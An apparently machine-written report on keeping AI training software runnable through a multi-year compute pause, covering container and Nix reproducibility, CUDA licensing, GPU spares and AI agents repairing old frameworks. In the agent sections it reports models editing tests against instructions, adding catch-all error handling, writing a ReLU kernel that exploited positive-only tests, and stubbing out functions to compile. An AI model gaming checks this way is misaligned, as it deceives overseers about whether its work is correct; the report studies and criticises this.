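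A mirror is complete only if it includes the dependencies' own dependencies. A mirror for DeepSpeed, which compiles its own kernels, also needs the CUDA toolkit installer. A team can check that the mirror is complete by installing everything from it on a clean machine disconnected from the internet.

### Why a container leaves out the driver

A container has its own files but shares the Linux kernel of the machine it runs on. The NVIDIA driver's hardware module runs inside that kernel, so a container can't bring its own. The driver's libraries have to match the module, so NVIDIA's container software makes the host's copy available inside the container when it starts. *NVIDIA Container Runtime hook*, part of the manual for the supercomputer container program Sarus, describes this as importing the GPU device and driver from the host. NVIDIA says the host needs a driver but not the CUDA toolkit,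 which the image can contain.

New drivers run old programs, so a team can run a 2026 container on a host with a 2031 driver, as long as the container has code for the host's chip. Keeping the old driver as well requires a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, or a physical machine with the old operating system. Neither option works if the old driver doesn't support the chip.

A stored image also depends on the program that runs it. In the forum thread *Php:5.4-apache Image 'Error response from daemon*, Mike asks why he can't download an old official image for PHP, a programming language. Another user got an error about an outdated image format, although the image for the next PHP version still worked. Docker, which makes the most widely used container software, lists support for downloading that format as removed in version 28.2. It promises support for cgroup v1, an old Linux mechanism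 for limiting a program's resources, only until May 2029. A team that kept an old operating system for its driver might then have to keep an old version of Docker too.

### How well old images and environments rebuild

Developers often publish the Dockerfile, a recipe for building an image, but not the image itself. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) repeated 5,298 image builds that had worked on GitHub in 2023. Less than two years later, only 72% still worked. The rate was 88% for Docker's official images, which experts maintain.

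A successful build often produced a different environment from the original. Malka and colleagues compared 1,096 rebuilt images with the originals and found that only 70 had the same packages at the same versions. In half of the rebuilt images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed. Following the usual advice on Dockerfiles, such as pinning versions, made only a small difference.

*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) reports that 56% of 2,000 GitHub repositories with Dockerfiles produced an image. Only 2.7% of these builds were reproducible bit for bit, and changing the build settings raised this to about 21%. Leftover caches, log files and unpinned versions caused many of the remaining differences. For a training team, this is a reason to store the finished image and treat the Dockerfile as documentation.

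Guix and the older package manager Nix, which share a basic design, have much better recipes. Each recipe identifies the exact source code by a cryptographic hash and lists the build commands and every dependency, each of which has its own recipe. The package manager builds each package in an isolated environment that contains only those dependencies. Users can later retrieve the entire package collection as it stood on a particular date, whereas the same pip command can install different versions on different days. *Reproducible container solutions for codes and workflows in materials science* (2025) therefore recommends building container images with Guix, so that users have both a dependable recipe and a file that is easy to run.

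In *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024) rebuilt the packages in a six-year-old Nix collection. Of the 14,461 packages that had built successfully in 2017, 14,452 (99.94%) built again. Three of the nine failures occurred because build scripts rejected the newer kernel or operating system, and one because a security certificate had expired. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), a larger study by the same researchers, covered 709,816 package builds from 2017 to 2023. More than 99% succeeded, and 69 to 91% produced identical files, depending on the collection's date.

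The gap between 99.94% and Docker's 72% exaggerates Nix's advantage. Both Nix studies built each package separately and took its source code and dependencies from a public cache, so a failure in one package couldn't affect another. If a framework required building 500 packages, the chance that none would fail at the 2024 study's rate would be (14,452/14,461)⁵⁰⁰, or 73%. That is still a good result after six years, since an engineer would probably have only one or two packages to repair.

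The studies also barely cover GPU software. According to Flox, a company that distributes Nix packages, the public Nix cache normally leaves out most CUDA packages because they are proprietary. It also leaves out versions of PyTorch built with CUDA. A user can compile PyTorch, which sometimes exhausts the memory of even a large machine, or download it from Flox's cache. That cache covers only the versions of the Nix collection that Flox has built. A team that freezes a release with Nix should therefore keep its own copies of the compiled packages as well as the build recipes.

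### Licences and deletion policies

Software Heritage can't preserve the CUDA toolkit in the same way as Megatron-LM, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of most of it. NVIDIA's *EULA* also permits users to distribute only certain parts of the toolkit, and only inside an application that adds substantial functions of its own, so a public archive would probably need NVIDIA's permission to offer the toolkit by itself. Debian, a Linux distribution, keeps its CUDA package in a separate "non-free" section and notes that the licence forbids changes to the binaries.

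NVIDIA has given some distributors permission to distribute CUDA. *Developers Can Now Get CUDA Directly from Their Favorite Third-Party Platforms* names Flox and three makers of Linux systems: Canonical, CIQ and SUSE. It promises prompt updates and free access to CUDA, but doesn't mention keeping old versions.

NVIDIA deletes old container images. In NVIDIA's *NEW* (2022), the team that maintains the CUDA images announced that it would delete them six months after support ended for the driver they shipped with, to stop customers from using abandoned software. CUDA 11.7.1 came with driver 515, whose support ended in May 2023, so its images were due for deletion that November. In late 2026 NVIDIA also listed a newer update to the same CUDA version as grounds for deletion. Under the driver rule alone, images for CUDA 13.0 would last until about December 2028, because support for driver 580 ends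 that June.

Deleting an image doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, but it breaks every Dockerfile that starts from that image. Malka and colleagues traced only 43 of the 1,462 failed builds in their Docker study to a missing base image. The share would probably be higher for CUDA containers after a five-year pause. NVIDIA has also changed the key it uses to sign its Linux packages, and machines with only the old key could no longer install them.

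A company can avoid most of these problems by copying what it needs before the pause begins. A public copy is harder to preserve. Governments could ask NVIDIA to deposit each toolkit and driver with a national library or the body that enforces the agreement, and to license them for use in a restart.

### Hardware for a frozen stack

A stored machine with its original chips avoids the problem of missing GPU code, but the chips wear out. Meta's Llama 3 run had GPU faults at a yearly rate of 11% per GPU, and its later job at 3.3 to 6%. Some of these GPUs worked again after a reboot. The number of spares for a cluster that runs continuously is

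spares = N × r × s × t

where N is the number of GPUs, r the yearly fault rate, s the share of faults that ruin the GPU, and t the number of years. The table gives the result for 1,024 GPUs over five years. The values of *s* are assumptions.

| Yearly GPU fault rate | Total faults | Spares if a quarter are permanent | Spares if half are permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 169 | 42 | 84 |
| 6% | 307 | 77 | 154 |
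| 11% | 563 | 141 | 282 |

Without spares, the cluster would shrink. At an 11% fault rate with a quarter of the faults permanent, each GPU has a 2.75% chance of failing permanently each year. After five years, about 890 of the 1,024 GPUs would still work, but only a third of the eight-GPU servers would have all their GPUs working. Technicians could fill 111 of the 128 servers by moving working GPUs between them. With tensor- and pipeline-parallel sizes of 8 each, the team could use 832 of these GPUs, and a 29-day run would take about 36 days.

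A cluster switched off for the five years should lose fewer GPUs, because it avoids most of the heat and electrical load. Meta's rates come from running clusters, so they don't measure how many fewer. But seals and cooling fluid deteriorate in storage, solid-state drives can lose data if they go without power for too long, and nobody notices a fault until the machines are on again. Running a few servers regularly and storing the rest would give some warning.

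Network parts need spares too. More than a third of the unexpected interruptions during the Llama 3 run had causes other than GPUs, such as faults in the network or the software. A switch connects many servers, so a failed switch can take out more of the cluster than a failed GPU. Compiled kernels don't depend on the switches and cables between servers, so a team could probably replace those parts with newer models and retune its communication settings. The NVLink connections inside a server, however, have to match the GPUs. Under the MIRI draft, factories could still make replacements for all these parts, so large stocks of spares would matter most if chip designs kept changing.

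Emulators run programs for old game consoles by imitating the original hardware in software. This works because a modern computer is far faster than the console. An ordinary server has no such advantage over an H100, which does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. If a server without GPUs could do 5 × 10¹² operations per second and the emulator wasted none of them, imitating 1,024 H100s at full speed would take about 82,000 servers. A real emulator would need many more because it would waste most of its operations. An emulator might still be useful for checking the arithmetic of one very small training step. For actual training on a later chip, the closest substitute is the driver's translation of PTX, which doesn't work for architecture-specific kernels.

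### The security cost of unpatched systems

A system frozen in 2026 would contain every security flaw researchers later discovered in its software. Published fixes make these flaws easier to exploit, since an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. Malka and colleagues point out in their Docker study that outsiders find it hard to check what the compiled files in a container image do, so containers add to the risk. An intruder could steal a model's weights, alter the training data or damage a run without stopping it.

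Isolation helps because most of these flaws are useful only to someone who can reach the machine. Training doesn't require the internet if the data and packages are on local storage. If the cluster has no outside connection and only a few people have accounts, an attacker needs an insider, physical access or an infected file that somebody brings in. Staff can reduce the risk from infected files by checking the hash of each incoming file, but they can do little about a dishonest colleague with a valid account.

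The isolated system is less convenient because engineers have to carry in every missing package, and programs that contact a server for a licence or certificate may stop working. Inspectors might also want remote monitoring, which would require a connection or a second, separate network. If they require a new driver with monitoring functions, the team can no longer keep the whole machine frozen.

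A compromise is to freeze only the container and keep updating the host's operating system and driver. These have the most control over the machine, and they continue to receive security fixes while the framework and its libraries stay the same. This works only while new drivers support the chip. The team should also keep the original driver in case a later one causes a fault.

### A minimum preservation set

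To preserve one release, a team would need at least the following:

| Item | What to store | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The framework and its dependencies at exact commits, with issue threads and design notes | Repairs and rebuilding |
| Binaries | The container image, the compiled packages and the program that runs the container | Running the release without rebuilding it |
| Toolkit | Installers for the CUDA toolkit, cuDNN and the ordinary compiler | Compiling kernels again |
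| Driver | Its installer, a matching operating-system image, and the firmware for GPUs and network parts | Restoring the original machine |
| Tests | The framework's tests and their results on the original machine | Separating new failures from old ones |
| Small dataset | Tokenised text in a fixed order, with the tokenizer | Repeating a reference run |
| Reference loss curves | Logs from several repeated runs, including one that resumed from a checkpoint | Detecting silent errors |
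| Expected throughput | Time per step and utilisation on one server and on larger clusters, with network settings | Detecting slow kernels and connections |

With only one log, an engineer couldn't tell a small bug from ordinary variation between runs. Storing intermediate values from a few training steps would also help.

The reference run can be small. Training a model with one billion parameters on two billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a little over an hour on eight H100s. At four bytes per token, the dataset takes up 8 gigabytes. The MIRI draft would allow this run without approval, even outside a monitored facility.

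### Why a yearly test run is worth the trouble

A team can use checksums to confirm that its stored files haven't changed, but many of the failures described above, such as the Nix package's expired certificate, happened while the files were intact. Courtès and colleagues describe another example in Guix. Old versions of Guix contain old code for downloading from Software Heritage, and when the archive began redirecting some requests to a different address, that code didn't follow the redirects, so automatic recovery failed. Trying to recover a package would reveal this bug, which checksums would miss.

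A useful yearly test would start with an empty machine that has no internet connection. An engineer who didn't prepare the archive would restore everything from it, run the tests, train the small model, and compare its losses and speed with the stored logs. This would expose missing files and passwords that nobody wrote down, and give another person practical experience with the framework. A second run on the newest available driver and chip would show early whether the release needed a rebuild.

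Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 20% chance that a hidden fault makes the copy unusable. After five years without tests, the chance that it still works is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If engineers test it every year and repair what they find, only faults from the last year can remain, so the chance is 80%. The repairs should also be easier, because engineers have only one year of changes to consider and the previous year's packages are more likely to be available.

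A test on one server can't show that the release still works on thousands of GPUs. The ten-minute test on 16,384 H100s described earlier could partly check this if an operator made a large cluster available every few years. Each test would also give the team new measurements of how long the cluster takes to start, save a checkpoint and recover from a failed server.

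## Repairing or rewriting an old framework with engineers and AI agents

When a yearly test shows that a stored release no longer runs, somebody has to repair it or write a replacement. The work has four parts: restoring the drivers, compilers and packages; updating the framework's calls to libraries that have changed; rewriting GPU kernels for a new chip; and checking that a large run still trains correctly. AI agents, language models that can edit files and run commands, can already do some of the work in the first three parts on smaller programs. There is much less evidence on whether they can check a large training run.

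### What real ports involved

Moving a framework from NVIDIA to AMD chips resembles reviving it after a long pause, because the team keeps the training methods but replaces much of the software underneath. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) describes such a port to Frontier, an American supercomputer with AMD GPUs. The framework was Megatron-DeepSpeed, which adds DeepSpeed's features to a copy of Megatron-LM. AMD chips can't run CUDA code, so the team needed versions of the kernels in HIP, AMD's similar language. DeepSpeed normally compiles kernels during a run, but this failed on AMD's software, so the team disabled the automatic compilation and compiled them all in advance. It also needed AMD versions of Apex and FlashAttention.

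*FinGPT* (2023) describes porting the same framework to LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, where researchers trained Finnish language models on up to 192 servers with four AMD GPUs each. They also continued BLOOM's training with its original settings. In a new framework, they would probably have had to convert BLOOM's checkpoint first.

A port can run correctly and still be slow. According to *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025), switching from ZeRO-3 to ZeRO++, a version that communicates less, raised per-GPU speed on Frontier by up to 40.5%. Fitting the sharding to the connections inside Frontier's servers added another 70.7%. If both gains applied to the same run, that run would be about 2.4 times as fast as with plain ZeRO-3.

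*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger port by Meta and AMD. Meta wanted to train its recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, on AMD's MI350X as well as NVIDIA's B200. Translation programs converted the CUDA code. AI agents then compiled the result, read the error messages and edited the code until it built. When AMD had no equivalent of a specialised CUDA library, agents could write a substitute.

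Tuning took more work. AMD's communication library was at first only half as fast as NVIDIA's, and engineers had to redesign parts of it to narrow the gap to 10–15%. These changes, together with new kernels and larger batches, made training up to 1.5 times as fast as with the direct port. Ten production models then trained about as fast on average as on the B200, although none used more than 128 GPUs. The team has also trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but has not yet published a detailed analysis. The paper has 58 authors, which suggests that a large group worked on the port, even with help from agents.

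A move between NVIDIA generations can be slow too, as the two-year wait for FlashAttention-3 on the H100 showed.

### Restoring the environment

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 51 published research programs. For each, the agent received the paper, the code and a new cloud machine without GPU drivers. It had 10 to 60 minutes to get the program working and could not use containers. A hidden script then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper and inspected the output. For one fine-tuning method, the script trained a model on 64 examples for three steps and checked for a file that only the new method would produce.

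The best agent, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 51% of the programs, but on only four of the ten from before 2020. The researchers' own installation scripts passed every check, so all the tasks were possible. Across the five models studied, the agents themselves ended 102 of the 181 failed attempts, often after testing something easier than the paper's experiment.

Exact version requirements are a particular problem. In *SetupX* (2026), an agent failed after several attempts to install acme, a machine-learning library that can use both TensorFlow and JAX, because the versions had to match so closely. Training frameworks have similar constraints between PyTorch, the toolkit and the chip. A team with a working container could skip most of this work, and a team with only a complete list of versions could still spare the agent from guessing them.

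### Updating interfaces

*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI agents on 203 upgrades that had forced developers to change their source code. Each upgrade had hidden tests, which were confirmed to fail without the developers' repair and pass with it. The best agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%) with an hour for each. Failed attempts often fixed some of the affected files and missed others. Instructions to read the migration guide and search the whole repository raised the number of successes by 15%, to about 115. Only ten of the tasks were in Python, so these results are weak evidence about PyTorch code.

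Suppose a frozen framework has five separate breaks, and an agent has an independent 49.3% chance of fixing each. It would have about a 3% chance (0.493⁵) of fixing all five, but on average it would fix two or three. That would save engineers a lot of time if they could tell which repairs had worked.

*RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou et al., 2026) studied a task closer to reviving a frozen release. Agents had to repair the source code of 193 Python repositories without changing the tests or package versions. Each repository's tests had passed in its original environment but failed on Python 3.13 with current packages. GPT-5.2, running in OpenAI's Codex, restored 49.7% of the repositories, while a conventional program that rewrites outdated Python code restored 14.5%.

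Four other models, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, seemed to restore 37–51%, but they had often edited the tests against instructions. When the researchers undid those edits, the range fell to 20–24%. Two of the models then tried again with the tests locked, and one of them, Kimi K2.5, rose from 22.8% to 41.5%, so it had been able to make many of the real repairs from the start. Anyone using agents on an old framework should therefore lock the tests first.

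Passing the original tests was weak evidence that a program worked. Lin and colleagues looked more closely at 34 abandoned libraries that passed their tests after repair. Only 22 worked in realistic use, and only 12 of those also had a relevant repair with no new bugs. Some repairs added code that hid failures by catching every error. In a training framework, a repair like that could turn a crash into a silent error.

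The agents all failed to restore the same 67 of the 193 repositories. They came close on some, but most of the others either contained compiled C extensions that would not build or needed changes throughout the code. DeepSpeed and Apex depend heavily on compiled extensions, so they would probably be among the harder cases.

### Writing GPU kernels

Researchers often measure how well models write GPU kernels with KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which a model replaces PyTorch operations with its own GPU code. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under stricter rules. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct kernel for 96 to 99% of the problems, depending on difficulty, with five attempts at each. But its kernels ran on average at only 0.88 times the speed of PyTorch, whereas under the original rules they had seemed to run at 1.43 times.

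Most of the difference came from a fairer comparison, because the original rules left out a fast mode for matrix multiplication that PyTorch users can turn on with one line. The rest came from cheating. One problem was to implement ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but all the test inputs were positive. GPT-5.5 therefore wrote a kernel that returned them unchanged, and the test recorded a 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues caught such kernels by also testing negative, larger and smaller inputs. In training, such a kernel would do serious damage because activations and gradients are often negative.

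Other studies have found similar problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%, and *LARK* (2026) mentions fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max gave correct results on 84.8% of the problems but used the required GPU language in only 43.8%, because its programs could pass by calling PyTorch instead. *KernelGenBench* (2026) blocks some calls to ready-made code to prevent this. For a team reviving a framework, calling PyTorch would be a fairly harmless failure, because the answers would be right but slow.

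Mathematical proof would be more reliable than testing, but it doesn't yet cover the kernels that matter most. According to *LARK*, an earlier system called ProofWright can prove that a kernel matches its specification only if the kernel works element by element, with each thread computing one output. This excludes matrix multiplication and attention.

Agents did better in Meta's AMD port. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate above 80% on dozens of production kernels, in about a tenth of the usual development time. In one case, the backward pass of an attention kernel took twice as long on the MI350X as on the B200. An agent found that many threads were waiting to update the same memory locations, and rewrote the kernel to add up the values locally first. This cut the pass from 32 to 14 milliseconds, and the whole model trained 25% faster.

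These agents had advantages over the models in KernelBench-Verified, which had to answer without running their code. They started with working kernels, could measure where the time went, and followed optimization advice written by Meta's engineers. The success rate is the companies' own figure, but the method suggests that an archive would be more useful if experts, before leaving, recorded how they tune kernels in a form that agents can use.

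The table lists the best result for each job.

| Job | Study | Best result | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the environment | Wang and colleagues | 51.0% of 51 programs | Hidden script ran part of the paper's experiment |
| Updating interfaces | Luo and colleagues | 49.3% of 203 upgrades | Hidden tests |
| Updating interfaces | Lin and colleagues | 49.7% of 193 repositories | Original tests, with the agent's edits to them undone |
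| Writing GPU kernels | Zhang and colleagues | 96–99% correct, at 0.88 times PyTorch's speed | Comparison with PyTorch on four kinds of input |
| Validating a large run | None of the above | – | – |

### The Bun port

None of these studies included Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model used in a much larger project. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of the model to port Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days with one engineer in charge, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

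Sumner began with a three-hour discussion with Claude about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, which became a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and he tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others looked for mistakes, seeing the change but not the reasoning behind it. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests until everything passed on six platforms.

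The agents also took shortcuts to get the code to compile, replacing functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it.

The new version seems to work well. Sumner reports that it is 2 to 5% faster in his tests and fixes 128 bugs. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code now runs on the new Bun.

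The port also introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. In one, an agent had left a placeholder number in a memory setting, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Every test passed, but some real projects exceeded the limit and crashed. A similar mistake in a training framework might appear only when the framework ran on thousands of GPUs.

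### What a training framework lacks

Bun's test suite made more than a million checks on each platform. Training code is harder to test this way because its results vary slightly with rounding and the number of GPUs. An agent that only had to match the first loss in an old log could succeed with the wrong learning rate. A better test would compare many intermediate values over several steps and use some data that the agent had not seen.

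Sumner could also run Bun's test suite on one cloud server, so agents could test repairs repeatedly at little cost. For a fault that appears only on 10,000 GPUs, testing each repair would occupy the whole cluster. Sumner also had the working original for comparison and had written its first version himself. After a long pause, a team might have neither a running copy of its framework nor anyone who knows the code that well.

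The table shows the estimated cost of some validation runs on H100s, assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour and the same speed as in the earlier examples.

| Validation run | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model with one billion parameters, two billion tokens | 8 | $17 |
| Model with 405 billion parameters, 100 steps | 2,700 | $5,400 |
| Model with 405 billion parameters, 4,000 steps | 108,000 | $216,000 |
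| Full run at the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | 694,000 | $1.4 million |

One known parallelism bug took 4,000 steps to change the loss by 3%. A test run of that length would cost more than the whole Bun port and, at 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, would also need approval under the MIRI draft. If the test found a fault, the team might have to repeat it after each attempted repair.

Most validation can cost less. Comparing intermediate results on one server reveals the same bug much sooner, so a team could let agents repair the code against such tests and use the large cluster only for the final check. These tests would not cover start-up delays, network congestion and recovery from failed servers, which depend on the real cluster. None of the benchmarks above tested agents on these problems.

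### Repair or rewrite?

The published methods may be enough to write a new framework. The main forms of parallelism follow from short equations, and papers describe how to combine them. Naur would also have recommended a rewrite.

torchtitan's results on up to 512 H100s are good evidence that a small framework can perform well. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has published two other compact frameworks, nanotron and picotron, the second of them for teaching. Code like this is easier for a new team to understand than Megatron-LM, which has options for many models and chips that the team might never use.

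Writing the code would probably be the cheap part. The Bun port cost about 31 cents per line of the original program. At that rate, agents could write a 20,000-line framework (a hypothetical but plausible length) for about $6,200. Writing from papers would take more decisions than translating existing code, so it could cost several times more, but that would still be small compared with the cost of a large training run.

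A rewrite is riskier at scale, because the new code would lack the many small fixes that developers made to the old framework after failures in real runs. The team would also have to convert old checkpoints and could no longer compare its results exactly with old logs. Repairing the old framework avoids these problems, but the team has to replace every dependency that no longer works.

The choice between repairing and rewriting probably depends on the chip. If the team still has H100s and the original packages, repair should be quicker and safer. On a much later chip, the old release might need a new PyTorch, new extensions and new kernels all at once. Writing a small framework for the current PyTorch could then be less work, as long as PyTorch's own training functions still worked after the pause. Even if the old framework ran on only one old server, engineers could use it as a reference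 by running the same training step in both programs and looking for differences.

### If governments destroyed the strongest models

If AI agents stay available and repairs remain legal, most software rot may take little effort to fix. This would help even the least capable teams, whether they were preparing an agreed restart or planning to cheat. The MIRI draft would leave existing models in service, so both groups could use them.

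Some advocates of a pause want governments to destroy the weights (the trained parameters) of the strongest models, because these models speed up the development of their successors. One version from September 2026 would cover models from the family that Sumner used. Destroying them could make a project on the scale of the Bun port much harder to repeat.

It would make less difference to routine repairs, because governments couldn't recall every copy of models whose weights are already public. One of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, restored 47.1% of the environments in Wang and colleagues' test, compared with 51.0% for the best private model. With the tests locked, Kimi K2.5, which is also public, restored 41.5% of the old repositories in Lin and colleagues' study, while GPT-5.2 restored 49.7%.

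Public models lag further behind closed ones at writing kernels. On KernelBench-Verified's single-operation problems, the public model Kimi K2.6 was correct almost as often as GPT-5.5, but its kernels ran at 0.32 times PyTorch's speed, compared with 0.90 for GPT-5.5. A team with only public models might therefore get an old framework running on a new chip but need human experts to make it fast.

Before governments destroyed the strongest models, engineers could use them as agents to write general versions of kernels that now exist only for one chip, add tests and document the code. The agents couldn't tune kernels for a chip that didn't exist yet. If the authorities could lower the permitted capability during the pause, a team that postponed this work might lose its best model halfway through a repair.
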